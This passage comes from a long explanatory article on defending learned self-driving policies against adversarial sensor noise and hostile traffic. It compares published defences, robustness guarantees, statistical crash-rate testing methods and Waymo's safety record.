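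Making the cars less cautious could cause the opposite failure. Waymo has also recalled its robotaxis because of problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, links the recall to a series of freeway incidents, including one in which a Waymo car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

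## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A defence can lower the collision rate just by making a car slow or likely to block the road. A fair test must also report how many trips the car completes, how fast it drives and how it behaves when nobody is attacking. The best-studied defence for driving policies is adversarial training, in which a policy trains against an attacker to learn to withstand attacks.

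### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training is a minimax problem. With $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, $\phi$ for the attacker's, and $L$ for the loss, which here is the negative of the policy's return, the designer wants

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\phi)\big]$$

The attacker tries to make the loss as large as possible, and the designer looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. Nobody can solve this exactly for driving, so designers usually alternate between training the attacker against a frozen policy and training the policy against a frozen attacker. If the attacker never changed, the policy might learn to beat only that attacker.

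In this version, the attacker gains what the policy loses, so the game is zero-sum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this as a common formulation. It can work badly when the reward covers more than safety. Suppose a policy earns its speed divided by 15 m/s at each step and loses 1 point for a crash, which also ends the drive. At 12.5 m/s, it earns 0.833 points per step. With 20 steps left, it would lose 1 + 20 × 0.833 = 17.7 points by crashing and 16.7 by standing still for the rest of the drive. The attacker gains only 1 point more from the crash, so it has almost no reason to prefer one, and the policy may get little practice at avoiding crashes.

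Attacking at every step during training causes a different problem, because the policy rarely receives an accurate reading. If the attacker always makes other cars appear farther away, the policy learns to brake earlier than its readings justify, and keeps doing so when they are accurate. If the attacker makes them appear closer, the policy may learn to ignore short gaps, which is dangerous once the attack stops.

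### Withstanding false readings

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called IGCARL, which sets an attacker against the driving policy in a general-sum game, meaning that the two sides have separate goals. The attacker is rewarded only for collisions, while the policy is also rewarded for speed. The attacker uses reinforcement learning, so it can plan a series of small errors that lead to a crash many steps later.

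Training puts two constraints on the policy. First, the attacker's network estimates how likely each action is to lead to a crash, and that estimate must be close to zero for the action the policy chooses from true readings. Second, the action it chooses from false readings must stay close to the one it chooses from true readings. Each constraint has a penalty weight that rises while the policy breaks the constraint and falls while it doesn't. A policy that ignored its readings would satisfy the second constraint perfectly, so the designer still needs the driving reward to make the policy respond to traffic.

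The test was the unprotected left turn from *Less is More*, simulated in SUMO, with 200 drives per evaluation. SAC-Lag is SAC trained with a safety constraint, and DARRL is an earlier policy trained against worst-case noise. Each cell gives the success rate, then the collision rate.

| Policy | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% / 0% | 41.3% / 58.7% | 3.5% / 96.5% | 1.0% / 99.0% |
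| SAC | 100% / 0% | 99.2% / 0.6% | 35.4% / 64.6% | 6.5% / 93.5% |
| TD3 | 74.4% / 22.3% | 57.0% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 45.3% | 5.3% / 76.5% |
| SAC-Lag | 100% / 0% | 98.5% / 1.4% | 16.8% / 83.3% | 4.8% / 92.3% |
| FNI-RL | 100% / 0% | 90.4% / 9.6% | 50.3% / 49.8% | 7.0% / 93.0% |
| DARRL | 98.5% / 1.5% | 97.4% / 2.5% | 57.3% / 42.8% | 68.2% / 31.8% |
| IGCARL | 100% / 0% | 96.0% / 4.0% | 74.5% / 25.5% | 87.2% / 12.8% |

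IGCARL clearly helps against larger noise, and without an attack it drives only slightly slower than PPO, at 12.6 m/s compared with 13.1 m/s. The abstract's claimed improvement of "at least 27.9%" is a relative figure for $\varepsilon=0.05$, where the gain over DARRL is 19 percentage points. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, three of the other policies did slightly better than IGCARL. SAC-Lag and FNI-RL learned to drive safely in ordinary traffic, but this gave them almost no protection at $\varepsilon=0.05$.

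IGCARL also did better at 0.05 than at 0.03, which is odd. An attacker who may change a reading by up to 0.05 can still change it by only 0.03, so the best possible attacker can't do worse with the higher limit. Either the attacker in this test was well short of the best possible, in which case 87% isn't a worst-case figure, or the researchers trained a separate policy for each limit.

Fan and colleagues also measured how much a policy's action changes when noise shifts its readings slightly in different directions. TD3's actions changed the least among the policies they compared with IGCARL, but it nearly always failed against the trained attacker. A policy can respond smoothly to each small error and still crash after many, so testing smoothness on single readings isn't enough.

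### Practising for the few moments that matter

The attack in *Less is More* needed only about three interventions to cause a crash. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a policy against an attacker limited to five per drive. The method, CARRL, makes the attacker save its interventions for critical moments and lets the policy learn from mostly true readings.

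At most five steps in a 30-step drive involve an attack, so ordinary training would use few examples of attacks. CARRL therefore stores attacked and normal steps separately and takes half of every training batch from each. It also requires the policy to act similarly on true and false readings, but only for attacked steps.

The tests used the same left turn, with 500 drives for each of five training runs. The cells again give success and collision rates, and the last column gives average speed without an attack.

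| Policy | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% / 0% | 17.8% / 82.2% | 12.7% / 87.3% | 10.0% / 90.0% | 13.0 m/s |
| SAC-Lag | 96.3% / 3.7% | 68.0% / 31.8% | 48.2% / 50.5% | 38.7% / 61.3% | 12.7 m/s |
| FNI-RL | 100% / 0% | 43.7% / 56.3% | 23.3% / 76.7% | 12.7% / 87.3% | 12.6 m/s |
| DARRL | 81.7% / 18.3% | 48.2% / 51.8% | 42.2% / 57.8% | 34.8% / 65.2% | 12.7 m/s |
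| CARRL | 100% / 0% | 96.3% / 3.7% | 95.6% / 4.4% | 61.3% / 38.7% | 11.0 m/s |

These are the best results of any defence against well-timed noise in this setting, at least up to $\varepsilon=0.05$, but the protection weakens quickly above that. At 0.07, the figures for CARRL and SAC-Lag are exact mirror images, even in their standard deviations, so one of them may be a copying error. The introduction pairs the 3.67% collision rate with a 46.1% reduction, but that reduction is in percentage points and comes from the test at 0.05.

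CARRL drives 15% slower than PPO even when nobody attacks. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the lower speed shortens it by about 28%. Some of the protection may come from driving slowly, which a developer could achieve with a lower speed limit and no adversarial training. Wei and colleagues didn't compare CARRL with a slowed-down PPO, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from lower speed.

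When both faced constant attack, CARRL's collision rate was 26.83% lower than that of a version trained under constant attack, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower. If both figures are percentage points, an extra third of CARRL's drives ended with the car neither crashing nor completing the turn, which at a real intersection would mean the attacker had blocked the road.

DARRL's results also show how much a comparison can depend on the baseline. Without an attack, it crashed in 1.5% of drives in the IGCARL study and 18.3% in the CARRL study, on what appears to be the same task. The later CARRL study does not include IGCARL in its comparison, although both papers come from the group behind *Less is More*. That group has therefore developed the attacks, the defences and the tests.

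### Training in hostile traffic

Adversarial training can also keep the sensor readings accurate and use a hostile driver. In *ARC*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) tried to repair the imitation policy that their adversarial vehicle had often caused to crash. They trained the lead car and the follower together, and the follower's objective was to minimise the lead car's success.

They found that pure competition made the follower either overly cautious or so specialised in hostile lead cars that it forgot how to follow a normal one. They therefore added a second term to its loss:

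$$L_P=-L_A+\lambda\,\lvert a^P-a^{IL}\rvert$$

Here $L_A$ is the lead car's own loss, $a^P$ is the follower's action, and $a^{IL}$ is the action the original policy would have taken in the same situation. The second term penalises the follower for departing from its old behaviour without a good reason, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The follower also trained against several lead cars at once, each with its own network, so that it couldn't specialise in one opponent.

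Kuutti and colleagues report up to 90.25% fewer collisions against new adversarial vehicles and no loss of performance in ordinary driving. The original policy had crashed about 800 times in 2,500 drives in this speed range, so even a 90% reduction would leave about 80 crashes.

Later methods use recorded city traffic in place of a single lead car. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces ADV-0, in which a traffic model proposes several paths for a nearby vehicle. If $P_0(Y)$ is the probability of path $Y$ in normal traffic and $J(Y)$ is the return that the policy would get if the vehicle took it, the ideal attacker chooses paths with probability

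$$P(Y)\propto P_0(Y)\,e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$$

The first factor keeps the traffic plausible, and the second favours paths that hurt the policy. A very small $\tau$ always selects the worst path, which was too hard for the policy early in training. A large $\tau$ leaves the traffic nearly normal, so the policy learns little. ADV-0 updates the traffic model by preference learning, comparing pairs of paths and making the more harmful one more likely. As the policy improves, the rankings change and the attacker shifts to the policy's remaining weaknesses.

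ADV-0 uses the zero-sum design that Fan and Wei's group rejects. ADV-0's developers argue that an attacker that aims only for collisions will miss other failures, and their attacker found cases in which the car stalled at an intersection or left its intended path. The disagreement may be more about the reward than the type of game. The ADV-0 reward penalises safety violations heavily, while the IGCARL reward deducts 1 point for a crash, as much as the car earns in one step at full speed. Training a driving policy against an attacker that aims only for crashes won't prepare it for one that tries to block the road.

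### Do the gains carry over to other attackers?

The ADV-0 study tested each trained policy against attackers that it hadn't trained with. It ran the tests in the MetaDrive simulator, using scenes from recorded Waymo traffic. The figures are crash rates averaged over six reinforcement learning algorithms. CAT and SAGE are other methods for generating hostile traffic.

| Training | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 attacker | CAT attacker | SAGE attacker | Heuristic attacker |
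|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% |
| Heuristic attacker | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |

The gains carried over to every attacker, and ADV-0 training worked better against the heuristic attacker than training on that attacker did. It also reduced crashes in recorded traffic and raised the share of the route completed from 69% to 74%, so the drop in crashes wasn't just the result of more timid driving. But the policies still drove poorly, crashing in about one in six scenes with no attacker even after the best training.

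The tests also included unusually dangerous scenes from real traffic logs. When other vehicles could react, the ADV-0 policies had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 90% for policies trained only on recorded traffic. Crash rates also fell for two learned planners, from 36% to 26% for PlanTF and from 40% to 31% for SMART, with some loss of efficiency.

When hostile traffic makes a crash unavoidable, every action gets the same penalty, so the policy can't learn which one was better. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that such scenes make policies overly cautious. Their method, AlignADV, checks whether a rule-based expert driver could get through each scene and trains the traffic generator to favour scenes where it could. This cut the number of unsolvable scenes from 606 to 20, while the average shortest time to collision stayed at about 0.58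 seconds. However, the expert is given every other vehicle's future path, so some scenes it can solve may still be impossible for a car that has to predict those paths.

AlignADV also predicts which scenes the current policy is likely to fail in and trains on those more often. The predictor is right only 73% of the time, but that was enough to improve training.

| Training | Crashes, normal traffic | Crashes, hostile traffic | Route completed, normal traffic |
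|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 40.3% | 73.7% |
| CAT attacks | 16.0% | 35.8% | 75.7% |
| Solvable attacks, chosen at random | 14.8% | 33.3% | 77.8% |
| Full AlignADV | 11.8% | 31.4% | 79.3% |

The full method reached a crash rate of 16% in normal traffic with about 41% fewer training steps than CAT. Removing unsolvable scenes made a smaller difference, lowering the crash rate in normal traffic by 1.2 percentage points. That is within the variation between training runs, and the test used only 98 scenes. The study by Mei and colleagues shares two senior authors, Wei Ma and Jian Sun, with the ADV-0 study, so it isn't independent support for the general approach.

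### What a guarantee covers

Adversarial training shows how a policy copes with the attackers someone tried, while certified robustness gives a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack within a stated limit. For the linear policy with 100 inputs, each weighted 0.1, no attack at $\varepsilon=0.02$ can change the output by more than 0.2. If the policy commands −0.5, which means braking at 3.8 m/s², the car is certain to brake at 2.3 m/s² or more. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ the output can change by 0.5, so the certificate no longer guarantees any braking.

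For a neural network, the calculation must allow for the worst case at each layer, so the guaranteed range is usually much wider than the range an attacker could reach. One alternative is policy smoothing, which adds random noise to the readings so that an attacker's small change makes little difference to what the policy receives. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) cites earlier work on both approaches.

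*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) looks for the largest observation error at which a policy's expected return stays above a chosen threshold. The worst-case return cannot rise as the permitted error grows, so a computer can find the limit by repeatedly testing an error size and halving the remaining range. The paper's motivating example is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. A car's designer would still have to decide what return is safe enough, because a high average return can include a few crashes.

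A guarantee can also be too loose to use. The ADV-0 study proves that a policy's return in real traffic is at least its return in hostile traffic minus

$$\frac{\gamma V_{\max}\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and $D$ measures how far the hostile traffic is from normal traffic. With $\gamma=0.99$, this is $140\,V_{\max}\sqrt{D}$. Unless $D$ is below about 0.00005, the formula subtracts more than the highest return the policy could ever earn.

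Certificates of this kind don't cover errors above $\varepsilon$, and an old camera image can differ from the current one by far more than that. Nor do they cover adversarial vehicles, which don't falsify any readings. Relying on the worst permitted reading can also make a car wait longer. If $\varepsilon$ allows an error of 10 metres, a cautious car turning left has to assume that the vehicles at both ends of a gap are each 10 metres further into it than they appear. It then needs an extra 20 metres, or 1.3 seconds of traffic at 15 m/s, and on a busy road such a gap may not come for a long time.

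### Comparing sensors and timestamps

A cross-check looks for disagreement between two sources that an attacker is unlikely to control at the same time. The GPS rule in TCP was a cross-check of this kind, because a patch on the road couldn't change the planned route. The AD² detector also uses this approach, comparing overlapping camera images.

Choosing an alarm threshold means balancing false alarms against missed attacks. Suppose two sensors measure the distance to the car ahead, each with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1 metre. The difference between their readings then has a standard deviation of 1.4 metres. An alarm set at three times that, 4.2 metres, goes off by chance in 0.27% of checks, or about once every 37 seconds at ten checks a second. Raising the threshold to 7.1 metres reduces false alarms to about one in 48 hours of driving, but an attacker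 can then shift one reading by several metres without setting off the alarm.

An alarm that goes off when sensors disagree doesn't show which sensor is wrong. If the car trusts the shorter distance, it is harder to make it crash, but a phantom obstacle can stop it more easily. With three sensors, the car can use the middle value, but this works only if the attack affects just one of them, and projected stripes can fool more than one type of sensor. Transfuser crashed under camera blur even though its LiDAR was accurate, so the comparison has to happen outside the learned network, which may have learned to rely on one sensor.

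Timestamp checks reject sensor readings whose recorded times don't match. They can catch an ordinary delay, but not the Split Temporal Adversary if it can also rewrite the timestamps. A sensor could sign each reading and its time with a secret key, which would prevent an attacker from passing off an old image as a new one. The attacker could still hold back the messages, and the car would then have to stop or continue without that sensor. Another check could compare the car's apparent motion in the images with its measured wheel speed. These conclusions are based on reasoning about how the attack works and need testing in closed-loop drives.

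### A separate safety controller

Some cars have a second controller that can overrule the learned policy. A simple one brakes if the gap to the car ahead is shorter than the stopping distance. At 13 m/s, with a half-second delay and braking at 7.6 m/s², that distance is

$$13\times0.5+\frac{13^2}{2\times7.6}\approx 17.6\ \text{metres}$$

A safety controller would stop many of the crashes in the experiments above, in which a policy accelerates towards a car it should have braked for. But it won't help if it uses the same false readings as the policy. If a stationary car 15 metres ahead appears to be 25 metres away, the safety controller also calculates that there is enough room. It therefore needs its own sensor, and preferably its own computer, because one break-in to a shared computer could compromise both controllers.

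The second controller can also take over when the policy's uncertainty is high. The survey of motion planning describes systems that estimate this uncertainty and switch to a more stable policy. One way to estimate it is to train several networks and measure how much their outputs differ. That should help with unfamiliar traffic, but an attacker who knows all the networks can look for noise that causes the same error in each of them. Their outputs would then match, and the car wouldn't switch.

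*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) treats in-flight safety checks as a supplement to robust training, or a replacement for it, for small drones when satellite positioning is unreliable. A drone with room around it has more ways to avoid a collision than a car in a lane. A car's fallback is often to stop, so an attacker who can trigger the safety controller can block the road. A backup that can drive the car slowly to the roadside is much better, but it has to keep working while the main sensors are under attack.

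### Attackers who know the defence

A defence may stop an attack only because the attack's designer didn't expect it. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to get around it. Gleave and colleagues' work on adversarial policies showed that retraining a victim protected it from the original attacker, but new attackers found new weaknesses.

*ARC* has the clearest test of this kind among the driving studies. After training the follower, the researchers trained new lead cars against it, and these caused far fewer collisions than before. The new lead cars were still limited to one lane and to the same speeds and accelerations.

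The attackers used against IGCARL and CARRL calculate noise from the defended policy's gradients, so they know its parameters. Neither paper reports whether the network that plans the attack was retrained from scratch against the finished policy. Retraining would take little compute, since training in the IGCARL study took at most 90,000 steps (3,000 drives of up to 30 steps each), compared with 10 million for the early CARLA policy. The ADV-0 tests used attack methods that the policy hadn't trained with, so they show that the gains transfer, but not that they would hold against an attacker who adapted to the finished policy.

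The checks around the policy have had less scrutiny. The attackers didn't try to fool the AD² detector, and Wong and colleagues didn't design their patches to get past the GPS rule that defeated them. By contrast, the robust tuning tested against BADControl has a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows, but only for a simplified model of the car. Nobody has a guarantee that covers a complete learned driving system in traffic.

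## What do these attacks show about testing deployed cars?

A developer can show that a car rarely crashes in ordinary traffic by driving it a very long way and counting the crashes. But an attacker creates dangerous situations deliberately, so that count is a poor guide to how the car would cope with an attack.

### How many miles without a crash are enough?

Suppose a car has a probability $p$ of crashing in each mile. The probability that it drives $n$ miles without a crash is

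$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

To be 95% confident that a car has fewer than $p$ crashes per mile, a developer needs to drive it $n$ miles without a crash, where $n$ is large enough that a car with a crash rate of exactly $p$ would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. This requires $n\approx 3/p$. Showing that a car crashes less than once in 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles without a crash.

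Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, use that crash rate as the limit for an imaginary car company, which they say would have to test for at least 100 million miles. But a car right at the limit would have a 37% chance of driving that far without a crash, so a clean record at that distance is weak evidence. After 200 million miles, the chance is still 14%. (Their appendix puts it above 50%, but the formula given there yields 14%.)

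A single crash during testing raises the required distance to about 470 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the car doesn't change. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, 300 million miles would take a year and a half. If Waymo changed the driving policy during that time, the earlier miles might not apply to the new version.

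### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Uesato and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, looked for a way to find failures with far fewer drives. They tested it on policies that drove alone in TORCS, where every drive used a new, randomly generated track. Any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The search worked as follows:

1. While the policy was training, the researchers recorded the shape of each track, how far training had progressed and whether the car crashed.
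2. They trained a small network on these records to estimate $f(x)$, the probability that the policy fails from a start $x$. Here, the start is the shape of the track.
3. They drew 1,000 new tracks at random and ran the finished policy only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.
4. If the car didn't crash, they drew another 1,000 tracks and tried again.

The predictor learns from weaker versions of the policy because the finished one fails too rarely. In a second experiment, the policy had to keep a simulated human body standing. One finished policy fell once in about 110,000 attempts. Its entire training took fewer than 300,000 attempts, and random testing would have needed more than that to have a 95% chance of finding a single fall. Earlier versions fell much more often, which gave the predictor more examples. The predictor only has to rank starting conditions roughly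 by how likely they are to lead to failure, so it can be useful even if it misjudges the finished policy's failure rate.

For the median of five policies tested in TORCS, random testing took 1,000 drives on average to find a crash, while testing with the predictor took five. The predictor cut the number of drives by a median factor of 198, with a range of 65 to 250. The search took about a minute, plus five minutes to train the predictor, compared with 2.7 hours for random testing.

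Uesato and colleagues also reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. They found no failures in one of the five standing policies, and in the driving task none of the few old tracks they could reuse caused a crash. A policy can learn to handle the exact cases it failed on and still fail on similar ones. A developer who checks each new version only against old accidents could miss this kind of weakness.

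The 198-fold saving was measured on a task that was easy for the tester. Even after extra training on tracks with sharper turns had made crashes roughly 20 times rarer, the policies still crashed about once in 1,000 drives. There were no other cars, and 12 numbers described each track completely. Far more can vary on a city street, so a predictor would need many more examples to learn which starting conditions are dangerous.

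### Recovering the ordinary crash rate

If a tester deliberately chooses difficult tracks, the share of drives that end in a crash will be much higher than in ordinary driving. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each crash a weight. Let $P_0(x)$ be the probability of a start in ordinary driving and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test. With $C_t=1$ if test drive $t$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimated crash rate is

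$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P_0(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}\,C_t$$

Suppose 1 start in 1,000 is dangerous, the policy fails in 10% of those, and it never fails otherwise. Its ordinary failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. A tester who draws dangerous starts half the time will get one failure per 20 runs on average. The tester gives each failure a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, because dangerous starts are 500 times as common in the test as on the road. The estimated failure rate is 0.002/20 = 0.0001, which matches the ordinary rate. The tester needs about 2,000 runs to collect 100 failures, compared with about a million in ordinary driving.

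In practice, the tester doesn't know exactly which starts are dangerous and has to rely on the predictor. Uesato and colleagues chose starts with a probability proportional to $P_0(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. If two starts are equally common but one has 100 times the predicted probability of failure, the test uses that one 10 times as often. They proved that this choice gives the most precise estimate when $f$ is correct.

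In TORCS, the method needed 750 drives to estimate the crash rate to within a factor of three in 95% of tests, while random testing needed 11,000. This roughly 15-fold reduction is much smaller than the reduction for finding a single crash, because an accurate estimate has to cover every kind of dangerous track, not just the worst one.

The researchers also used the estimates to choose between 50 versions of a policy for standing, saved at different points in training. After 500,000 random tests, 36 versions still had no failures, so the researchers couldn't rank them from those tests. With the predictor-based method, they chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would select. Later versions weren't always more reliable than earlier ones. An update to a car's software could therefore make the car less safe without causing a crash in a test of ordinary length.

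### When the predictor misses a danger

The method depends on the finished policy failing in roughly the same situations as its weaker versions. If late training fixes the old failures but creates a new one, the predictor has no examples of it and may rate the starting conditions that lead to it as safe.

If the worked example had a second kind of dangerous start, as common as the first, and the policy failed in 10% of those cases too, the true failure rate would be 2 in 10,000. If the predictor rated this second kind as safe, the test would use it 100 times less often than it occurs in ordinary driving, or once in 100,000 runs. A test of 10,000 runs would have only about a 1% chance of including a failure from it. In the other 99% of tests, the estimate would be around 1 in 10,000, half the true rate.

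In the rare test that finds such a failure, the weight of 100 adds one percentage point to the estimate, making it about 50 times too high. The average over many tests is correct, but a developer normally runs the test once and will probably get a result that is too low.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that predictors trained on weaker policies usually overestimate danger, which makes the test less efficient but not misleading. For the standing task, they used a predictor that gives higher failure probabilities to unfamiliar starts. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, and using the random estimate if the random tests produce several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help if the missed danger is too rare for random testing to find.

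Their estimates were accurate in TORCS, which is good evidence that the predictor had missed no important kind of crash there. But to check the estimates, they had to measure the true crash rate with 5 million random drives. No one could do that on a real road, so a developer would find it much harder to tell whether the predictor had missed a kind of crash.

### Accident risk and attack risk

In the first version of the example, with one kind of dangerous start, an attacker who can always create that start faces a failure rate of 10%. That is 1,000 times the ordinary rate, although the policy is the same. If $A$ is the set of starts that the attacker can create, the two risks are

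$$R_{\text{accident}}=\sum_x P_0(x)\,f(x),\qquad R_{\text{attack}}=\max_{x\in A} f(x)$$

The accident risk is an average over ordinary driving, so a rare dangerous start hardly affects it. The attack risk is the highest failure probability the attacker can reach. Uesato and colleagues proved that if $f$ is known, the quickest way to find a failure is to repeat the start with the highest $f$. They intended this for testers, but an attacker would do the same.

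The attack risk also depends on how reliably the attacker can create the dangerous start and how many attempts are possible.

| Situation | Probability of at least one crash |
|---|---|
| One ordinary drive | 0.01% |
| One attempt that creates the dangerous start half the time | 5% |
| One attempt that always creates it | 10% |
| Ten attempts that always create it | 65% |

An attacker targeting one particular car may have only a single chance, but one who would settle for any car in a large fleet can keep trying. If the cars run the same software, a method that works on one will probably work on the others. Human drivers differ more in how they react, so a trick that works on one driver may not work on another.

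A policy can be better on one measure and worse on the other. A policy that fails 0.1% of the time from every start has ten times as many accidents as the policy in the example, but an attacker who can choose any start makes it fail only 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% for the example policy. The adversarial vehicle that reversed the safety ranking of two highway policies exposed a difference of this kind.

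Retraining the policy to handle the dangerous start makes both accidents and successful attacks rarer. Rerouting the car around junctions where that start is common also makes accidents rarer, but an attacker who can create the same situation elsewhere is just as likely to succeed. A developer therefore has to measure accident frequency and resistance to attack separately.

The expected harm also depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker targets 1 in every 100,000 drives and succeeds 10% of the time, the fleet's total crash rate rises by only 1%. This is a reasonable argument for preventing common accidents first. But attacks could become much more frequent once someone publishes a working method, whereas wet roads and sudden lane changes don't become more frequent when people learn about the car's software.

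### What does a failed attack prove?

A successful attack within realistic limits proves that the policy has at least one weakness. If a fixed attacker causes no crash in 100 independent drives, the tester can be 95% confident that this attacker's success rate is below about 3% in those conditions. A different attacker might still succeed more often. For example, the search tool that looked for BADControl's backdoor found no crash with one controller, even though the right manoeuvre could reliably make that controller crash.

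An attack can fail because the policy is robust, or because the attacker trained too briefly or had a badly chosen reward. A tester can rule out some of these explanations by checking that the same attacker succeeds against a policy with a known weakness, and against the policy under test once the attacker's limits are loose enough. For example, an observation attack that can replace every reading with any value should nearly always cause a crash if the car has no independent safeguard, so if it fails, the attack is probably faulty. After these checks, the tester should train a new attacker against the finished policy and report the smallest limit at which it succeeds.

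The ranking of policies also depends on the assumed attack. DARRL crashed more often under well-timed noise than under delayed readings, while the opposite was true of PPO. The attacker's goal matters too. In whole-system tests, a GPS-based rule blocked steering attacks but didn't prevent a patch from stopping the car. A single "robustness" figure is therefore of little use unless it comes with a description of the attacker's access, knowledge, limits, number of attempts and goal.

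A fair test of a deployed car would also compare it with a human driver, since people can mistake a fake sign for a real one too. Xiao and colleagues' careful-driver check provides this comparison for hostile traffic. Camera noise that a person wouldn't notice has no similar standard, so developers have to decide how much resistance to it is enough.

### What can robotaxi crash records show?

Waymo's record covers far more driving than any of the experiments. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Clubic reports that, by Waymo's calculation, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in five metropolitan areas. The rates per million kilometres in Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* work out to about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.8 for human drivers.

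Waymo made this comparison itself. It applies a 32% correction to human injury crashes because people don't report all of them to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 75%. Auto.cz notes that the comparison excludes freeways, covers only places with practically no snow and doesn't account for differences such as the time of day.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, independently checked a smaller part of the record. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million autonomous miles. Clubic adds that Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, but that its overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers. An average across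 cities can therefore hide a city where the cars do no better than people.

Together, these figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the conditions where they drive. Those roads include plenty of careless and aggressive drivers, so the cars have already encountered bad driving. The record is much less precise for the most serious crashes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, or 55 fewer, which implies about three crashes compared with the 58 it expected from human drivers. With so few crashes, random variation alone leaves a range of about 85% to 99% for the true reduction.

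Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Even if there had been none in 271.3 million miles, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the average for all American driving. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell onto the road and died after another car hit them.

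A crash report doesn't necessarily reveal an attack. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and the review concludes that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of the 78. However, if a false obstacle had made a Waymo brake suddenly and another vehicle had hit it from behind, the crash would appear in the same category. Nothing suggests this happened in any of these cases, but an investigator would need the car's sensor data to rule it out.

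One crash appeared to be deliberate. An SUV cut in front of a Waymo, reversed into it after it stopped, then pulled forward and reversed into it again. Waymo's cars probably drove over 100 million miles in this period, so attacks as obvious as this one seem to be very rare. But a driver who deliberately braked at a chosen moment would look like any other bad driver, so the number of attacks identified in crash reports is only a minimum.

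When Waymo's cars did make mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, although the car wasn't qualified to drive there. It stopped in the right-hand lane because there was no shoulder. Just over two minutes later, an SUV tried to get around the car and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. No attacker was involved, but the case shows the damage someone could do by making a car stop in the wrong place.

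American operators have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, since 2021. A stopped car that delays traffic for an hour without causing a crash doesn't appear in these figures. A record of blockages would need separate reports of how often cars stop without good reason, where and for how long.

Near misses are more common than crashes, so a developer can learn from them sooner. In a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the European Commission describes a test of warning signs on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Such monitoring could reveal that a car often follows too closely, but it is less likely to expose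 a weakness that needs a rare trigger.

### Do any rules require tests against attackers?

None of the main rules and standards for self-driving cars appears to require testing a driving policy against traffic designed to make it fail, or against deliberately manipulated observations. Several require developers to consider security or unusual situations, and a careful developer could include such tests. The four documents below cover security, AI safety or the overall argument that a vehicle is safe.

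| Document | Subject | Legal force | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Protection of vehicles against cyberattacks | Binding in countries that apply it | Manufacturer must test that its security measures work |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Security engineering throughout a vehicle's life | Voluntary | Developer chooses tests based on the risks it identifies |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | Voluntary | Developer chooses tests that fit the component's safety requirements |
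| UL 4600 | Safety case for an autonomous vehicle | Voluntary | No fixed road tests or pass marks |

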